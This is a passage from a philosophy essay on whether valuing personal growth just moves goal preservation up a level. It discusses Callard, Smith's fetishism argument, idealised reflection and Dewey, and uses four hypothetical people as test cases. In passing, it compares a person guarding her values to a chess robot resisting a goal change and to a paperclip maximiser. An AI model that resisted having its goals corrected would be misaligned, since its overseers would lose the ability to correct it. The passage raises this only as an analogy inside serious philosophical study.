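But a person who holds a criterion can use it to tell better from worse, which the student cannot yet do. Callard observes that aspirants have to rely on other people to assess how they are doing. Her target is therefore closer to C. S. Lewis's changeless good than to a criterion of her own. The student might wish throughout to value whatever is good, but that wish would not help her tell a fine performance from a dull one.

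The charge that valuing growth only moves goal preservation up a level fits some people who seem far more changeable than the student. Callard discusses an investment banker who had wanted to be a clown as a teenager and eventually left Wall Street for clown school. His way of life changed much more than the student's, but he already knew what he wanted and only had to act on it.

An aspirant may even aim to lose the value that drives her. According to Callard, someone who is trying to become kind cannot yet be fully kind, because part of her attention is on her own progress. When she hurts a friend, she worries about how it reflects on all her work on empathy. If she succeeds in becoming kind, she will attend to her friend instead of watching herself, and will have no reason to preserve her growth value. Wolfson (2024), in *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, finds this picture unrealistic,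 since two people who are becoming friends are usually interested in each other and not in their own skill at friendship. That seems true of most friendships, but Callard's picture may fit someone who hopes to become less selfish.

Wolfson's main objection is that a person can already have a partial grasp of a value, and that this is enough to guide her. Suppose the student once heard a piece that baffled and intrigued her, and then read a critic who had heard more in it than she had. She takes the class to hear more, and she can give that as her reason now. When her enthusiasm flags, she reminds herself of what drew her in. The student who pinches herself and seeks her teacher's approval could also give a reason now, though a less flattering one. She feels guilty for not enjoying something she thinks she ought to enjoy.

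Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, makes a similar case from experience. Katsafanas once hated running, but liked being outdoors, having a clear mind and facing a challenge. With practice, running became almost effortless and brought new pleasures, such as holding to a course despite pain. Katsafanas had enough reason to run at every stage, but the reasons changed.

Callard would probably call this self-cultivation, in which people develop a taste they already see the point of, like someone who joins a gym for her health. But Katsafanas came to love running for its own sake, and nobody could have deduced that from a liking for fresh air. The second line of the dilemma therefore looks too strong, because a new final value can develop from old ones without being contained in them.

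The critics seem right that the student needs some reason she can recognise now. This does not support the charge that valuing growth only moves goal preservation up a level, because reasons that change from month to month are not a fixed criterion. The charge is more plausible for the guilty student, if she really wants to admire whatever cultivated people admire. She wanted that before the class began, and if they took up folk songs, she would make herself sit through those instead.

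### Learning and being led astray

The cult member seems to fit the description of an aspirant. She cannot yet see the point of total obedience, so she relies on senior members to assess her progress. She pinches herself to stay awake during the leader's talks and trusts that she will one day understand them. If her later self sets the standard, she will very likely meet it.

In her book's next chapter, *Self-Creation and Responsibility*, Callard answers that aspiration is a kind of learning, and people cannot learn a value that does not exist. Nobody can aspire to become a gangster, because there is no value in being one. If total obedience is worthless too, the cult member is not aspiring, although she thinks she is.

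This describes the difference, but she cannot use it to find out which side she is on. Callard accepts that aspirants give up familiar goods for something that may not be good. Wolfson warns that an aspirant may be working towards an illusion, and doubts that Callard has grounds for excluding the gangster. A recruit to a gang, for example, can learn to value its code of silence and build his life around it. If the theory is only about how people come to value new things, he counts as an aspirant. To exclude him, Callard has to add a view about which things are really valuable.

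Aspirants might be able to judge a teacher by whether they need less help over time. Callard compares a good teacher's help to the support a child needs while learning to ride a bicycle, which shrinks as the child learns to balance. A group that wants its members to depend on it forever would fail this test, but a more skilful group could pass by training its members to keep themselves obedient. Aspirants could also ask people who already have the value, but this is not much safer, since a cult can have many contented members. It is also impossible if nobody else holds the value yet. Katsafanas notes that Callard's examples are all conventional, in that the aspirant has people to learn from.

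Taylor advises people to re-examine their deepest evaluations. He thinks they are most likely to get these wrong, because these are the least clear and the most open to self-deception. Suppose the leader orders the cult member to inform on a friend, and she feels uneasy. Her doctrine classes the unease as weakness. Someone following Taylor's advice would ask whether that description was correct, and so might catch a mistake that the cult member will miss.

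Looking again can also fail. The cult may have trained her feelings along with her opinions, so that she feels uneasy only about her own disloyalty. Taylor also recognises that some evaluations become compulsive, and that people may still feel guilty about things they have carefully and openly judged to be all right. Unease can therefore be a sign that a principle is bad, or it can remain from a bad principle the person has already rejected.

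Neither philosopher gives people a test that would confirm, while they are changing, that the change is an improvement. A fixed criterion would provide one, but the test would be only as good as the criterion. If the cult member made obedience her criterion, she could measure her progress precisely, but her measurements would never give her a reason to leave.

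## How much is kept when only a thin criterion is kept

If everyone who values growth keeps one criterion of improvement for life, how much of themselves they keep depends on what the criterion contains. A man who counts a change as improvement only if it makes him more devoted to chess keeps that devotion, which is the most important thing about him. But a criterion can be thin, naming its object only in general terms. Someone might keep a thin criterion and lose every particular thing she cares about.

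Consider four people. Cora counts a change in her values as an improvement if it makes her less cruel. Gwen wants to value whatever is good. Rita wants the values she would reach through informed reflection. Hugo wants to keep growing and has no fixed idea of what he should grow into.

Suppose there are only ten possible final values, such as honesty, comfort and concern about cruelty, and a person can have or lack each one. That gives 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 combinations. Cora's criterion rules out the 512 that lack concern about cruelty and does not distinguish among the rest. Gwen's criterion rules out nothing by itself, because it does not specify which values are good. Once she has an opinion about each of the ten, it picks out exactly one combination, which would change if her opinions did. So Gwen could end up with any of the 1,024, but at any given moment her criterion is much stricter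 than Cora's, because it allows only one combination rather than 512.

### Wanting to do whatever is right

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), the philosopher Michael Smith argued that the wish to do whatever is right is "a fetish or moral vice". Gwen has a similar wish, to value whatever is good, and his criticism applies easily to it too.

How much is kept depends on a distinction between two kinds of desire. A man who wants a sloop may want a particular boat he has seen in the harbour, or he may want any sloop. *Smith on Moral Fetishism* (Lillehammer 1997) uses this example to separate two ways of wanting to do what is right. Someone with a *de re* desire ("about the thing") wants to do particular things that are in fact right, such as keeping a promise or feeding a hungry child, without thinking of them as right. Someone with a *de dicto* desire ("about what is said") wants to do what is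 right, whatever that turns out to be. *De Dicto Desires and Morality as Fetish* (Carbonell 2013) points out that a person can have the *de dicto* desire with no idea of what is right, or with a terrible idea of it. If she thinks it right to beat up homeless people, she will want to beat them up.

Smith imagines a man who intends to vote for a libertarian party until a friend argues him out of it. She convinces him that his values are fundamentally mistaken, not just that the social democrats would do more for them, and he then wants to vote for the social democrats. Aboodi (2013), in *Why Good People Reevaluate Underived Moral Beliefs?*, names this man Sam.

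Smith used the example against externalists, who hold that judging an act to be right does not by itself make anyone want to do it.

1. When good people change their minds about what is right, their desires reliably change to match.
2. If the judgement alone does not produce the new desire, some desire that Sam already had must explain it.
3. His desire to promote libertarian values cannot explain it, because that desire would keep him voting as before.
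4. So externalists must say that Sam wanted all along to do whatever is right, and wants to vote for the social democrats only because he now thinks this is right.
5. But good people care directly about honesty, justice and their children, and not only because caring about them is right.

Smith compares the person in step 4 to a man in an example by the philosopher Bernard Williams. The man can save only one of two people, and he saves his wife. Williams thought the man would have "one thought too many" if he needed to think both that she was his wife and that morality allowed him to save her.

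Smith's own explanation is that in a rational person, judging that something is right produces a direct desire to do it. If Smith is right, Sam did not need a lasting desire about values to replace his most fundamental ones, which counts against the relocation charge. A defender of the charge can reply that Sam's tendency to want what he judges right lasted through the change. But Sam need not value that tendency or do anything to protect it.

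### People who are unsure of their values

Smith's critics generally agree that a person would be cold if rightness were the only thing she cared about for its own sake. But they deny that wanting to do whatever is right is a fault in someone who also cares about particular people and causes. Lillehammer describes a woman who goes to a party while she is tired of her husband and indifferent to his feelings. She meets someone charming and judges that an affair would be wrong. She has no direct concern for her husband that evening, but her standing wish to do what is right can still restrain her.

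The wish to do what is right can also help someone whose values are changing. Carbonell imagines a painter who comes to believe that morality requires him to give up art. His love of painting won't disappear at once, and perhaps it shouldn't, since a commitment he could drop at will would hardly have been deep. While he still loves painting, his wish to do what is right can get him to act on his new judgement.

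Bosco (2025), in *Is De Dicto motivation manifestly a no-go?*, compares morality with health. Haley wants to eat whatever is healthy and relies on doctors and dietitians to tell her what that is. Nobody would call this a vice. Caring about a particular food, such as spirulina, for its own sake would be closer to a fetish. Haley is also better off without that kind of attachment to spinach, because leafy vegetables are healthy for most people, but doctors warn patients who take the blood thinner warfarin about the vitamin K in them.

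These cases show that Gwen's kind of wish can be harmless or useful. Aboodi argues for something stronger, that good people need it in order to question their basic values. Wanting equality gives a person a motive to promote equality, but no motive to ask whether it is worth promoting. Having another value that conflicts with the first doesn't supply that motive either. In Aboodi's example, Isabel values both keeping promises and reducing suffering, and could prevent a great deal of suffering by breaking a promise. Her concern about suffering may make her wish that promises did not matter, but concluding for that reason that they don't would be wishful thinking. To examine the question honestly, she has to care about whether promises really matter.

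Aboodi argues that curiosity is not enough either. Sam should re-examine his politics before the election rather than after, and should not spend the week before it wondering whether states can own property on the moon. If he only wanted to know the moral truth, he would have no reason to prefer one inquiry to the other, but he does have a reason because he wants to act on the answer.

If Aboodi is right, the wish to value whatever is good is the best candidate for something that lasts through every deliberate revision. The wish can be vague. Someone like Taylor's inquirer may begin with only a feeling that one of her principles has led her wrong in a particular case, but she is still trying to get something right. Aboodi also allows that in some good people the wish may be an unconscious disposition, which would last even though they don't consciously defend it as a value.

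Zhang (2021), in *Why de dicto desires are fetishistic*, defends Smith against the reply that good people have both kinds of desire. Zhang uses the philosopher R. Jay Wallace's definition of a fetish as an investment of interest in something that does not deserve it. For example, a man who is in love with his shoe collection is no less a shoe fetishist if he also cares about many other things. Zhang thinks rightness does not deserve to be a goal either, so a person who pursues it has a fetish even if she also loves her family and is honest for honesty's sake.

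This is fair to Bob, but less clearly fair to Gwen. Carbonell discusses buck-passing, the view that calling something valuable only reports that it has other features that give us reasons. T. M. Scanlon's example is a discovery that is valuable because it helps us understand how cancer cells develop. Once we know this, the discovery's value gives us no further reason to tell people about it. On a similar view of rightness, someone who knows why an act is right and gives its rightness extra weight is counting the same reasons twice. But someone who is unsure what is right cannot make this mistake, because she does not yet know which reasons to count, and "whatever is good" is just the best description she has of what she is looking for.

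Carbonell gives the example of a voter who must decide whether to support a higher minimum wage when economists who care about the poor disagree about it. The voter has no direct desire to vote either way, but she studies the question because she wants to vote for whatever turns out to be right. Weatherson has extended the charge of fetishism to people who act on how likely they find each of several moral views, and *Moral uncertainty and fetishistic motivation* (2016) defends them. They seem to be in the same position as Carbonell's voter.

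Smith's charge is therefore more convincing about the husband at the water's edge than about people who doubt their values. Aboodi argues similarly in *The wrong time to aim at what's right* that aiming at what is right is less virtuous than another motive for the same right act only in some circumstances, such as when it would be better to act directly from love.

The philosopher James Dreier offers a compromise in which a good person has a second-order desire to want whatever she judges right. Zhang examines it in *Motivational Internalism and the Second-Order Desire Explanation*. When David judges that scientists should stop using chimps in medical research, this second-order desire makes him want them to stop. He then wants this for its own sake, not on condition that it is right, and it leads him to other desires, such as the desire to find substitutes for the chimps. Zhang argues that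 every rational person would have the second-order desire, because it makes her desires more unified and coherent.

Dreier's model has the structure that the relocation charge describes. But the second-order desire only helps to create David's concern for chimps, and doesn't protect it afterwards. David now has an ordinary final value, and the ordinary argument for goal preservation applies to it. If he later suspects that there is a good argument for using chimps, his concern for them gives him a reason not to listen, and his second-order desire has to compete with that reason.

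### Which conditions make reflection ideal

Rita's criterion concerns how she comes to have her values, not what they are. Many writers define a person's "idealised" preferences in this way, as those the person would have after reasoning well with all the facts, plenty of time and no pressure.

Smith's own theory of value was of this kind. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) recalls arguing in the earlier book that something is desirable if people would want it for its own sake once their desires were immune to reasoned criticism. This meant that they were free of ignorance and error, and that their desires were suitably general and formed a coherent whole. But two people could meet these conditions and still want very different things, so Smith added the requirement that everyone who met them would converge on the same desires. Smith still defends a theory of this type, but now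 thinks that the book's way of arriving at it does not work.

If values converge, Rita's criterion would lead everyone to the same ones, and it would be nearly as demanding as Gwen's, even if nobody could yet name those values. Otherwise, it might lead her almost anywhere, depending on the values she starts with.

The conditions on reflection are not neutral either. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) make this point in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, an essay about AI systems that change what their users want, such as song recommenders. They point out that conditions like full information and freedom from pressure are themselves preferences about preferences. Some people feel that their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives, and they would not accept calm, fully informed reflection as the test of what they really want.

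Suppose Rita must decide whether to take a job abroad or stay near her dying father. Alone in her study, she concludes that her work should come first, but at his bedside she concludes that he should, even though she knows the same facts in both places. If ideal reflection requires freedom from pressure, she should perhaps discount what she thinks at the bedside. But Smith, following Williams, thinks people are open to criticism for lacking a desire they would have if they vividly imagined its object, and by that test she should perhaps discount what she thinks in the study. She could reflect on which of these conditions matters more, but her answer might also depend on where she is and what mood she is in. Once she settles on a definite procedure, it may already favour one kind of life.

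Rita might care about reflection only as a way to find out what is good. In that case she has Gwen's criterion and a favourite method, which she would give up for a more reliable one, just as the student exchanged one judge of her values for another. But she might care for its own sake that her values come from her own reflection. Franklin and colleagues call this a preference-change preference, and they note that it can matter to people even when they approve of the resulting preferences. On one account they discuss, learning and deliberate work on one's own character are acceptable ways to change, while manipulation and induced addiction are not.

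### Growth with no end beyond itself

Hugo's criterion resembles an idea of the American philosopher John Dewey. In *Education as Growth*, a chapter published in 1916, Dewey rejected the view that children grow towards the fixed goal of becoming like adults. He thought children should become more like adults in their ability to deal with scientific and economic problems, but that adults should become more like children in their curiosity and openness of mind. He wrote that growth is relative to nothing "save more growth" and that it is an end in itself.

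One objection is that people can grow in bad directions. A burglar can become more expert at burglary, so it seems that we must also specify what a person should grow towards. In *Experience & Education* (1938), Dewey agrees that the burglar may grow as a burglar, but he asks whether growth in this direction "promotes or retards growth in general". Becoming an expert burglar might help the man develop in other ways, or it might cut him off from the chances and habits that would let him do so. Dewey leaves readers to decide which, and adds only that growth in one direction meets his standard if and only if it leads to continuing growth.

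Dewey presumably expects us to answer that burglary prevents more growth than it allows. A burglar has to hide what he does from most of the people he meets, and he may spend years in prison. Dewey's other examples also show growth being limited. An experience can make people callous, so that they get less from later ones, or it can increase a skill while leaving them in a rut. A spoilt child learns to expect everyone to give in to him, and so never learns to persevere with anything difficult.

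But suppose the burglar is never caught, and spends his free afternoons learning Portuguese and the cello. He seems to pass Dewey's test, even though he still robs people. Respectable choices also close off some kinds of growth. Dewey observes that someone who becomes a doctor or a stockbroker grows less responsive to things that would have interested her in another career. To decide whether a choice promotes growth in general, Hugo therefore has to weigh the possibilities it opens against those it closes, and the meaning of "growth" doesn't determine how to weigh them.

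Dewey can supply more guidance, but only by making the criterion thicker. Stikkers (2015) explains that Dewey understands growth qualitatively, as an increasing ability to experience the world as rich, intense and complex. In the 1938 book, Dewey also argues that we should prefer democracy because it gives more people a better quality of experience. This would count against the burglar, since his victims' experience matters too. But someone who judges by the quality of everyone's experience has a fairly definite idea of what is good. If Hugo adopts that idea, he can condemn the burglar, but he can no longer claim to value only growth.

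### The four people in the same situations

Suppose that Cora, Gwen, Rita and Hugo each face four situations. A philosopher gives them an argument that people should tell each other the truth even when it is crueller than a lie, and they can find no flaw in the argument. They get the chance to work for a year in a field hospital in a war. Someone offers them a pill that would randomly reset their ten final values but leave their beliefs and criterion unchanged. A surgeon offers to remove the criterion and leave everything else alone. Their ordinary values would also give them reasons for and against each option, but the table covers only the reasons that come from their criteria.

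| | Cora: less cruelty | Gwen: whatever is good | Rita: informed reflection | Hugo: growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument for cruel honesty | Resists | Accepts | Accepts if it survives reflection | Accepts if it would help him to grow |
| Year in a field hospital | Accepts if it would soften her | Accepts if it would improve her judgement | Accepts if it counts as information, not pressure | Accepts if it would open him to further experience |
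| Random pill | Resists, to protect one value | Resists more, the surer she is of her values | Resists | Usually resists |
| Removal of the criterion | Resists | Resists while she might still be mistaken | Resists unless reflection approves | Resists if he would stop growing without it |

Some arguments for honesty could persuade Cora. If the philosopher showed that lies cause more cruelty in the long run, Cora would change her mind about lying. But the philosopher is arguing that honesty matters more than avoiding cruelty, and Cora will judge that proposal by how much cruelty it would lead to, just as the paperclip maximiser would judge the case for ecosystems by how many paperclips it would lead to.

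Gwen has no such barrier. If the argument convinces her, she will already want to value honesty more highly, though, like the painter, she may need time for her feelings to catch up. Hugo's response is odder because it depends on what accepting the argument would do to him, not on whether the argument is sound. Suppose the philosopher went on to prove that the best life is one in which people stop developing at forty. Gwen would try to live that way, while Hugo would have a reason to reject the conclusion however good the proof was. His criterion therefore closes him to one kind of argument, as Cora's does, although it sounds more open than hers.

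The year in the field hospital is harder to judge in advance. Lillehammer mentions that someone with a mercenary attitude to human life might come to care directly about other people's suffering after experiencing the horrors of war. The same experience could also make a person callous. Cora and Hugo know which outcome they would want, since callousness would make Cora more cruel and narrow Hugo's later experience. Gwen has to decide whether war teaches people what matters or distorts their view of it. She can't wait and see, because the year may change the judgement she would use to assess it. If any of them declines, the reason is caution about a particular risk rather than a wish to stay the same.

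The pill gives the most surprising result. Cora has only one value to protect, and the pill gives her a 50% chance of keeping it. If the chemist changed the recipe so that concern about cruelty always survived, her criterion would give her no reason to refuse, even though she might lose everything else she cares about. Gwen would usually refuse both pills. Suppose that for each of the ten values, she thinks there is a probability *p* that she is right to have it or to lack it, as the case may be. She then expects to be right about 10*p* of them now. A random pill would make her right about five on average, so by her own standard it would cost her

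10*p* − 5.

If *p* is 0.9, she expects to lose four, and if it is 0.6, she expects to lose only one. If *p* is 0.5, she has no idea whether any of her values are right, and she expects to lose nothing by taking the pill. Under her criterion, her present values matter only as her best guess about what is good, so her reason to protect them weakens as she becomes less sure of that guess.

Rita objects to the pill because it bypasses her reflection. But it leaves her able to reflect, so she could start again from her new values. If informed reflection leads to the same place from every starting point, as Smith's theory required, she would lose only time. If it does not, the pill might permanently take away the values she would otherwise have reached. Hugo worries instead that a random set of values would connect badly with everything he has learned so far. Dewey thought that people whose experiences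 are disconnected become scatterbrained, however lively each experience is, and cannot control what they make of later ones. But if Hugo had been stuck in the same habits for ten years, the pill might be what he needed.

All four have some reason to refuse the surgeon, but the reasons differ in how long they last. Cora fears that without her criterion she would not notice herself becoming cruel, and she will have this reason as long as she lives. Gwen's reason might not last. If Smith is right that wanting to value whatever is good is a fetish, a person with entirely good values would not have this want, so by her own criterion Gwen should get rid of it. She could also reach this conclusion without going as far as Smith, if she thinks, like Callard's aspirant to kindness, that really good people attend to their friends and not to the quality of their own values.

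Aboodi considers a similar view, on which questioning one's basic values is a ladder that good people can throw away once they have climbed it. Aboodi replies that fallible people can never be certain they won't need the ladder again. A person may hold a true moral belief and then meet a clever argument against it, or discover that the teachers she trusted were unreliable, and it would be irresponsible not to think again. This gives Gwen a good reason to keep her criterion, but only as a safeguard, and the reason would be weaker if she made fewer mistakes.

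Rita would refuse to let the surgeon operate before she had thought about it. If she reflected carefully and concluded that she would be better off reflecting less, her criterion would support the operation. Hugo might not need his criterion, since children grow well without wanting to. He has a reason to defend it only if he would otherwise become complacent.

### Thin criteria, firmly held

If Gwen's wish to value whatever is good is itself one of her final values, she is practising goal preservation whenever she acts to keep it. Suppose the surgeon offered instead to make her value whatever is popular, and promised her a comfortable life in return. She might refuse any offer, lie to the surgeon about her plans, and lock the door. An observer who saw only this behaviour could not tell her from the chess robot resisting having its goal changed to checkers.

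Yet if the observer learned what Gwen was defending, he would still know hardly anything about what she would want in ten years. Unlike the robot, she also has a reason to welcome correction from anyone who may know better. The word "merely", in the claim that growth merely moves goal preservation up a level, is most misleading about people like her. It is much less misleading about Cora, who could change a great deal but would always resist becoming more cruel, although most of us would be glad that she resisted.

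How open Gwen is in practice, however, depends on her beliefs as well as her criterion. Suppose she is certain that obedience is good, that independence is bad, and so on through all ten values, and that her values already match these beliefs. Then *p* is 1, and she has the strongest possible reason to protect her values. She will treat anyone who tries to change them as a threat to her goodness. Cora might be easier to persuade than Gwen if she often wondered whether she had understood what cruelty is. A cult leader would therefore not need to change Gwen's wish to value whatever is good. He would only have to make her certain that obedience was good and keep her away from anyone who might give her a reason to doubt it.
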